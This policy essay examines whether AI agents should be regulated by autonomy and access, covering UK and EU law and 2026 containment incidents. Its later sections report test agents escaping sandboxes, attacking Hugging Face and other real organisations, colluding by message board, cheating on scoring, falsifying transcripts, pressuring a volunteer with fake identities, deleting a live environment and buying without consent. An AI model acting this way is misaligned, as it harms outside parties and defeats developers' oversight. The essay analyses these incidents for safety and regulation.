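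This is a practical problem for companies that use someone else's agent. A shop might let an agent check the status of orders but want to assess it again before it can request refunds. If the contract gives the supplier a general right to update the service, the supplier might add the ability to request refunds without asking the shop. The Legal 500 suggests that contracts specify which changes need notice, testing or approval, such as a connection to another company's service or the removal of a confirmation step. These terms would work much like an access rule, but would bind only the companies that agreed to them.

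### Bank accounts and regulated activities

UK financial law depends on what a company does, whatever technology it uses. The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it from authorisation. Payment services, credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions may require it. The FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond providing information to move money, arrange loans or make investments.

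An agent could cross this boundary gradually. In an example from The Legal 500, an assistant at first helps people understand their household spending. Later, it recommends credit products or helps users apply for them, and its provider may then need authorisation as a credit broker, even if the model hasn't changed.

Under UK payment rules, a company may need the FCA's permission just to gather information from a customer's accounts at other banks, even if it can't move any money. In the US, Meta's Muse can use people's bank balances, investments and mortgage information to give personalised guidance, but Cyprus Mail reports that the UK version can't. Meta wants to connect Muse to British banks after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

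This is the clearest case in the UK of existing law, rather than a law about agents, limiting what an agent can access. It supports premise 4, at least for bank data, because the FCA already has a licensing system and banks control the accounts that hold the data. There is no similar gatekeeper for most of what people keep in their inboxes.

The FCA also wants financial firms to prepare for customers who deal with them through agents. A bank should work out how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions, and who would be liable for those payments. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies to develop a framework for agents in finance. The framework would cover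 agents' identity and the authority that people delegate to them, so it could resemble access rules.

Rules that depend on activity also leave gaps. In October 2026, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that tools offering general information instead of individual recommendations are outside financial regulation. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), he thought the boundary might eventually have to move, but regarded this as a question for Parliament and society. ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* reported that the FCA's Mills Review had recommended a formal review of how to regulate general-purpose language models in finance. Only 40 percent of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on financial advice from such tools, according to The Paypers.

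Online safety law has a different gap. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that a chatbot is outside the Online Safety Act if it interacts with only one user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Adding a web search tool could therefore bring a chatbot under the Act, so tool access can already determine whether the law applies. However, the search provision was meant for search engines and doesn't address what an agent might do after its search.

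### Agents with no single intended purpose

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the developer specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its purpose is a listed use in fields such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor work in these fields, such as a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

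Classifying a system by the use its developer sells it for is easier with a single-function product than with an agent. Take an office agent that reads files, searches the web and sends emails. If its developer sells it for ranking job applicants, it is high-risk. If the developer sells it as a general assistant and prohibits its use in hiring, it probably isn't, but an employer could still tell it to rank a folder of applications.

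Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. The employer would then be responsible for testing and documenting an agent that it didn't build and may not be able to inspect. Many employers wouldn't realise that a single instruction had this effect.

An assistant advertised for "any office task" is harder to classify. Hiring is an office task, so a regulator could argue that the developer intended this use. The developer could reply that, by this reasoning, every general assistant would be high-risk. A company that wants to avoid the duties for high-risk systems has a reason to keep its description vague or to prohibit uses that it knows are common.

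Classification by purpose also depends little on what a system can access. A program that scores applicants is normally high-risk even if it can't open a file or send a message, while a coding agent with credentials to a company's live systems normally isn't, because software maintenance isn't listed as a high-risk use. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. The high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover such an agent unless its developer intended it as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

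The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Five gaps in the EU AI Act

For agents that the Act does cover, Gardhouse and Oueslati identify gaps in five areas: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. They think the Act applies to agents in principle but that its requirements often don't suit them.

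The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes that someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and two competent officials might decide the same case differently. The Act's robustness requirement fits agents better, but it concentrates on technical backups, and an agent can also fail because its objectives gradually shift over a long period of work.

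The gap in oversight is more relevant to the argument for regulating autonomy. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, as if that were enough to prevent harm. If an agent has placed 40 orders before anyone stops it, some may be impossible to cancel. Gardhouse and Oueslati also object that the Act treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention. They want more emphasis on automatic logs and software that detects unusual behaviour, which would help when an agent acts faster than a person can follow.

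The AI Act's rules on data are written for developers who assemble a dataset before release and can protect the personal information in it, but Daniel's agent would receive new information with every email. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that such an agent has no single original purpose against which to judge its later use of data. In the EU, data-protection law would still give Ana some protection because it applies alongside the AI Act, but it also depends on the purpose for which data is used and is hard to apply to agents that do many different tasks.

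The gap in covering misuse comes from how the Act divides responsibility. Model developers must address the risk that criminals will use their models for attacks, and the main duties apply to models the Act presumes powerful because of their training compute. Companies that build agents on those models have only general cybersecurity duties. The Act also names attacks such as data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), but not prompt injection. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the Act does mention inputs designed to make a model err, and a regulator could reasonably treat a hidden instruction as one of them.

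Equity concerns have less to do with access to tools and data. Gardhouse and Oueslati worry that well-funded users will benefit most from agents, and that agents will repeat and magnify biases over long tasks. The Act requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but many high-risk uses are exempt, including hiring by private employers. The assessment is also periodic, while how an agent makes decisions may change as people use it.

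To close these gaps, Gardhouse and Oueslati recommend technical standards for high-risk systems and guidance from the EU's AI Office for developers of the most powerful models, but they don't propose a new trigger. The standards should cover, for example, human oversight of agents and how to handle data that an agent collects continuously. The guidance should explain which uses of a model in agents its developer has to foresee, and who must deal with risks that arise when several agents interact.

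These changes could add requirements about autonomy and access without new legislation. But standards for high-risk systems wouldn't help with an agent like Kiro if the high-risk rules don't cover it. Guidance could reach it only through the developer of the underlying model, who may know nothing about the credentials a customer gives the agent. Legislators would have to change the Act's triggers to cover such an agent because of its access.

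### New regulation or old law?

UK regulators seem to be applying existing law to AI agents. Rathi told Parliament that the FCA's priority was to make full use of its existing powers and that it wasn't yet asking for more. The FCA's October good-practice guidance on AI creates no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The DRCF's March paper also leaves responsibility unchanged. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence, however autonomous the agent is.

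There are also signs of change. The law firm Ashurst concludes from the same paper that the regulatory implications grow with an agent's autonomy, from a tool that summarises a document to one that pays expense claims by itself. The paper distinguishes old risks that agents make worse from new ones, such as an agent taking several legal and commercial steps in one go without the user seeing them. The regulators now expect companies to reassess an agent when its abilities change, and the ICO and FCA are working on how people delegate authority to agents.

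The DRCF has also asked whether consent is the right way to protect consumers. Wiggin, another law firm, reports that the regulators doubt consumers can manage the risks of AI alone, given how complex and fast it is. If they act on that doubt, they might limit what an agent can access even when its user would allow more. This would go further than their current advice to check an agent's settings. But the March paper isn't a statement of policy, and the regulators have only asked for views on consent.

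Most of what the regulators have done about agents has little legal force of its own.

| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| DRCF letter | States expectations; existing law still applies |
| Meta's amended terms | Part of Meta's contract with its users |
| ICO monitoring of Muse | Voluntary |
| FCA statement | Explains expectations; the need for authorisation is binding |
| Global Privacy Assembly resolution | Not binding |
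| ICO guidance on agents | Due in spring 2027 |

The UK's response therefore supports a modest version of the forecast. Regulators are paying more attention to autonomy and permissions when they apply existing requirements, but they haven't changed who those requirements cover. Data-protection, consumer and financial law never regulated by model size, so this isn't a move away from that approach. Parliament could still add a compute threshold for the largest models without repealing any of these laws.

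Enforcement would be stronger evidence. If the ICO fined a company because its agent could read an entire inbox to find one delivery date, developers would have to treat data minimisation as a real limit on access. Malcolm writes that the ICO will act against organisations that rush to market without considering privacy or giving users meaningful control, but with Muse it has started with a voluntary scheme.

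## Keeping agents inside the environments where they are tested and run

The ICO can limit an agent only through the company behind it, and often only once people are using the agent. A developer testing an agent has far more control, because it decides what the agent may access, runs the computers involved, and can switch the agent off at any time. If people can specify and enforce limits on access, as premise 4 requires, developers should be able to do so during testing, but several leading AI companies tried and failed in 2026.

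### What containment does

Containment is technical isolation that keeps an agent inside its assigned computing environment. Unlike a permission system, which checks an agent's actions against rules, containment is supposed to make everything outside the environment inaccessible. Developers usually use a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that runs the agent's commands. If the agent deletes every file in the sandbox, the developer discards it and starts another.

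A completely sealed sandbox wouldn't be much use, because the model that issues the commands runs on other computers and many tasks require the agent to download software. The agent could escape through any connection opened for these purposes. Developers also run thousands of copies of an agent at once and usually want each to work alone, so they have to close the sandboxes to one another as well as to the internet.

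Containment is hardest during cybersecurity tests, because testers instruct an agent to break into a computer and often switch off the safeguards that customers would get. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that these tests favour models that persist and work around obstacles, and that testers run the tests many thousands of times.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

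In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They could install software from a service that OpenAI hosted. All the agents shared this service, which had its own internet connection for fetching software and contained flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. The agents used it to leave one another messages and to get online.

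Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never took part.

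The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of another service, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) does not name. They then took over a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

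Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity in its systems. It could have found out much earlier. In late May, while OpenAI was still training the model mainly responsible, one of its teams had seen agents posting messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents overloaded the shared service in early July, and OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter controls, but the agents were online again by 8 July.

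The tests were part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these probably had no solution. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had worked out the expected answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how agents obtained their answers, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

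Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A permission system can prevent this by accepting approvals only from a person, but these agents had already got around the limits OpenAI had set.

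The three independent researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. They had to use AI agents to read most of the material, and one of those agents had taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The researchers don't think it deceived them, but they couldn't confirm this.

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

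OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in all (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)). Anthropic had intended the models to have no internet access and had told them they had none. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside laboratory that built the tests, had left the connection open, so the models didn't need to defeat any isolation to get online.

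One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. A third model failed to reach its simulated target, searched the internet for alternatives, and broke into another company's application.

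The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed the attacks. The earliest attack dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work, and found no other cases as serious.

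Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will see events this rare, and a single one can harm a company that never agreed to take part. A failure rate that might be acceptable for an ordinary office program may therefore not be acceptable for agent tests.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their conduct matches what their developer intends. The models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. It later revised its view and, in a fuller assessment, also blamed the models' conduct, saying that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm.

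The evidence for this came partly from replaying the incidents with altered details. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious package, acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic made it clearer that its surroundings were real, but it behaved much the same unless the signs were unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked the company with the matching name, was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

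### Google, Meta and government websites

Other developers disclosed similar incidents. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model was meant to stay within the scope of the test, but it found information online and guessed credentials that it believed were within that scope. Meta has also said that its AI hacked another company, according to a BBC News report cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

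Pistillo and colleagues also list press reports that OpenAI's agents interfered with US government websites and got into an Australian one. When agents interfere with government services, the people at risk are citizens whose records an agency holds, and those citizens have even less say over a developer's tests than Hugging Face did.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training and reached an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI's own monitoring flagged the behaviour, within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A month earlier, the company had said that staff should pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that class, OpenAI should have stopped the run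 much sooner. OpenAI then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The case suggests that detection has improved faster than response. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing. In September it needed minutes, but the agent could still work for hours after a person started investigating.

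### What the UK's AI Security Institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure in July, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to know what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data.

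In ten of the 122 runs covered by AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test and acted on the real internet, taking 19 such actions in total. Two of these actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs must all have involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
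| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the project's volunteers to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that some outcomes depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

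AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

The agents never broke out of their sandbox, so AISI doesn't regard this as a failure of containment. The problem was closer to badly written permissions. The instructions said which simulated networks were in scope and listed several systems that weren't, but OpenAI notes in its account of the tests that they didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed to succeed.

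Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs, about 21 percent, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so in general. The runs weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The model had also been told to hack something, with its usual filters off, in a configuration customers can't buy. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

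In September, AISI reported results for OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, from tests on a simulated internet. Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again off. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra went out of scope in a minority of cases even when the instructions made the scope explicit.

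OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The rankings may differ because AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so a model that often tries and fails would score better than one that occasionally tries and succeeds. The tasks also differed. A regulator who wanted to relax containment for well-behaved models would have drawn opposite conclusions from these two tests.

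Neither set of percentages applies to ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure in the tests behind the Hugging Face incident could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. But that reduction is less reassuring for a model that people use many millions of times, and AI developers often run their own models without these protections.

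### Weak isolation or bad conduct?

These incidents seem to support access rules, because a test agent had access it shouldn't have had and this harmed outsiders. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, told PBS that the task is increasingly to govern what authority agents have and which of their actions need approval.

Anthropic's case fits this reading best. The company believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned, and it admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence. As a simple, inexpensive remedy, it now asks outside testers who use its models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every test. An inspector could check the block by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox.

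The rule could also cover how testers word their instructions. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, which was false and may have encouraged them to treat real companies as simulated. It now recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if a connection is left open. It also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents tend to look for workarounds when the intended method is unavailable.

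OpenAI's case is harder to explain this way. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it was secure. The agents got out by finding flaws that nobody at the company knew about, and after OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, they got out again. OpenAI was already trying to do what a law requiring isolation would have required. Government inspectors might have objected to a shared service with an internet connection, but they could easily have missed the flaws too.

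Cotra draws the opposite lesson to Gan's. She told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look just as hard for holes if their motives stay the same. Astra's results support her point about capability, since it broke through far more of the isolation software in OpenAI's test than Sol did.

How the model behaves also matters. Anthropic rebuilt parts of its incidents as simulations and gave them to several models. In one simulation, the task could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in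 a real one.

Monitoring could address both problems, because it doesn't require perfect containment or a perfectly behaved agent. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but they weren't running on those tests. But one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

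Premise 4 therefore holds only in part. The limit was easy to specify, since "no internet access" is about as clear as a rule can be. Anthropic could have enforced it, and doing so would have prevented real harm. But for the most capable agents, whether a limit holds depends on what the agent can do and how hard it tries to get out. An access rule for these agents would need a capability test to determine how strong the isolation should be, live monitoring, and a deadline for stopping a run.

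Stricter isolation can also make tests less realistic. An agent that can't download a tool may look less dangerous than it is, and AISI had enabled internet access to make its tests realistic. AISI plans finer controls on what its agents can reach, and will now require testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Regulators would have to allow similar exceptions for testing, or the access rule would weaken the capability tests it depends on.

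### Laws that apply before release

Most product rules take effect when a company sells something, but OpenAI kept the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack for internal use and never planned to release it. Toh argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

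California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of internal-use risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. But the law doesn't require a sandbox or any other particular safeguard.

The duty to report incidents under California's law is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to produce it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. California could argue that this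 falsification qualifies because the tests were about hacking, not deception, but OpenAI could dispute how much it raised the risk of catastrophe.

The EU's rules seem to apply earlier. The European Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large pretraining run until the model is retired. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A Commission spokesperson said the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

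Some legal experts are less sure. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around placing products on the market. Taking a model off the market has no effect if nobody can buy it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a developer could also announce that it has shut down one model and carry on with another. He suggests that regulators clarify which measures they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems. Such limits would be an access rule within a law triggered mainly by training compute.

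The EU has also had trouble getting information. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't submitted a required report on a May incident in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The AI Office can't order a developer to improve its containment after an incident the office doesn't know about.

The US federal government has so far relied on a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could test whether a company's sandboxes actually contain its agents, but a company that ignored the findings would not be breaking any law.

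### Safety cases before training

The agents behind the Hugging Face attack had begun leaving one another messages during training in May, so a rule that applied only to finished models would have come too late to stop this.

OpenAI has proposed safety cases before training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's response to the attack suggests what that evidence might include. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models, studied how they behaved, and checked its safeguards. For models at least as capable as Sol, it also began requiring monitoring of their reasoning in all training and testing with tools.

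For a run like this, a useful safety case would have to cover both what the model can access and how it behaves. It could list every connection out of the training environment and report what happened when a model tried to escape. It would also need to show how the developer looked for tasks that reward cheating. When Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could get by cheating.

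The weak point is who decides whether the argument is good enough. Before July, OpenAI had reasons to trust its sandbox and could have written them down. An outside reviewer might have asked why all the agents shared one service, but only with enough time and access to find out that they did.

### Tracking permissions inside AI companies

Developers also use agents for their own research, with access that test agents aren't supposed to have. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research, are concerned that companies are gradually delegating the work, the checking and finally the decisions to agents. An agent with bad goals could then influence how its successors are trained and tested. It wouldn't have to escape to do this, because the company would have given it the access.

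People already check very little of what these agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. If an incident produced 5,000 serious flags, reviewers working at that pace would need 100 weeks to read them all. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough to stop agents that act within seconds.

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues proposed a federal standard for what AI companies should disclose about this. It would combine two measurements:

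- how autonomously agents do each kind of research task, on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy;
- what agents can use without a person's approval, such as computing power for experiments, training runs and the tests that evaluate new models.

Companies would also list the decisions they reserve for people, such as deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents, and report any case where an agent made one anyway. They would test human approval by slipping in flawed proposals and counting how many their staff rejected, as a bank could do with payment requests. US airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray displays.

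The proposal treats autonomy and access as separate risks that are most dangerous together, which supports premise 3. But it would require companies only to report permissions, not to limit them, and it is aimed at the companies that existing laws select by compute and revenue. It is therefore evidence that some experts want requirements to move towards autonomy and access, though the proposal would keep the existing compute and revenue triggers.

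Bills in Congress would go further. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers over AI, and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A third bill, from 2025, would have the Department of Energy develop recommended containment protocols. Emergency powers are useful only if the government learns of an incident while it is still happening. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for about a week when OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

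## Which risks access rules reach and which they miss

An access rule works by making someone withhold a permission, such as a password, a budget or a network connection. It can therefore reach a risk only if the harm depends on a permission controlled by someone who will obey the law. Premise 5, that limits on autonomy and access cover the risks that matter, holds only if those risks meet this condition. An emergency order to stop an agent has a similar limit, since it is useful only if someone willing to obey it can cut the agent off.

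Access rules can prevent harm by criminals when someone else controls what an AI agent can access. For example, a thief who emails hidden instructions to a company's AI assistant can't use it to steal customer records unless the company has given the assistant access to those records and a way to send them.

| Risk | Does the harm pass through a permission? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental deletion | Yes, the right to change a live system | The company that uses the agent |
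| Leak of private data | Yes, the rights to read and send data | The user or the company |
| Hacking by a customer | Partly | The attacker controls the agent's tools; the developer and the target control the rest |
| Dangerous advice | No, text is enough | Nobody, though the developer can limit the answers |
| Mass persuasion | Only when the AI has to approach people | The platform |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | Yes, but the user sets it | Whoever runs the model |
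| Loss of control | Yes, until the agent gets around it | The developer or deployer |

### Accidents and leaks

The December 2025 outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro is a useful test, though Amazon disputes the usual account. Gardhouse and Oueslati say the regional outage lasted 13 hours, a figure Engadget attributes to a Financial Times report (*13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). The newspaper also reported that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate an environment (CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

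Amazon replied that the problem affected one service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It blamed "misconfigured access controls" instead of AI, and called the interruption brief without giving its length. A spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. A senior Amazon employee had told the Financial Times that engineers let the agent fix a problem without intervening.

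Both versions support an access rule. Whether the agent or the engineer was at fault, the change went through because Amazon had given the engineer's role too much power over a live system. Amazon calls this a problem of access and not of autonomy, but if the employee is right, it was both. Either a narrower role or a person checking each command might have prevented the outage on its own. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems but, as The Stack points out, hasn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access for agents.

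*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions two similar accidents. In one, an agent deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before buying anything, but the training failed. Payment software that refused to charge the user without confirmation would have stopped the purchase regardless of the model's output.

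Access rules also cover leaks of private data, as long as they restrict combinations of permissions as well as each permission separately. The law adds more here than it does for accidents like Amazon's. Amazon suffered most of the consequences of its mistake, so it already had a strong reason to fix the role. When a company leaks its customers' records, the customers suffer much of the harm, so the company may spend less on prevention than they would want.

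### An attacker who controls the agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

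The attackers connected Claude to widely available security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote software that divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. They also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work without a person, based partly on requests that came faster than a human could make them. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an attack, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review and approve the plan.

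The spies running the campaign approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take, so the campaign could have complied with a rule requiring human approval at important points. A limit on the agent's tools would have worked only if the spies obeyed it, because they chose the tools and ran them on their own systems.

The targets controlled the permissions inside their own networks. Claude tried stolen credentials on one internal system after another to find out what each credential would open. Least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions it needs, would have limited that access and could have reduced what the attackers took, though it couldn't have kept them out.

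Anthropic also had some control, because the attackers needed its model. Over ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Banning accounts restricts a customer's access to a model, whereas an access rule restricts an agent's access to tools and data. The case for screening customers also depends on capability, because a developer has little reason to screen customers of a model that can't hack anything.

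Most of these details come from Anthropic alone, which can see only how people use its own models. The company also reports that Claude often exaggerated its success, claiming to have credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, and more reliable models would save them that work.

### Advice that helps someone make a virus

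Premise 5 looks weakest for dangerous advice, because a chatbot with no tools can still give it. How much this matters depends on how much the advice helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a modified virus that scientists commonly use to carry genes into cells.

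Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through each task. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

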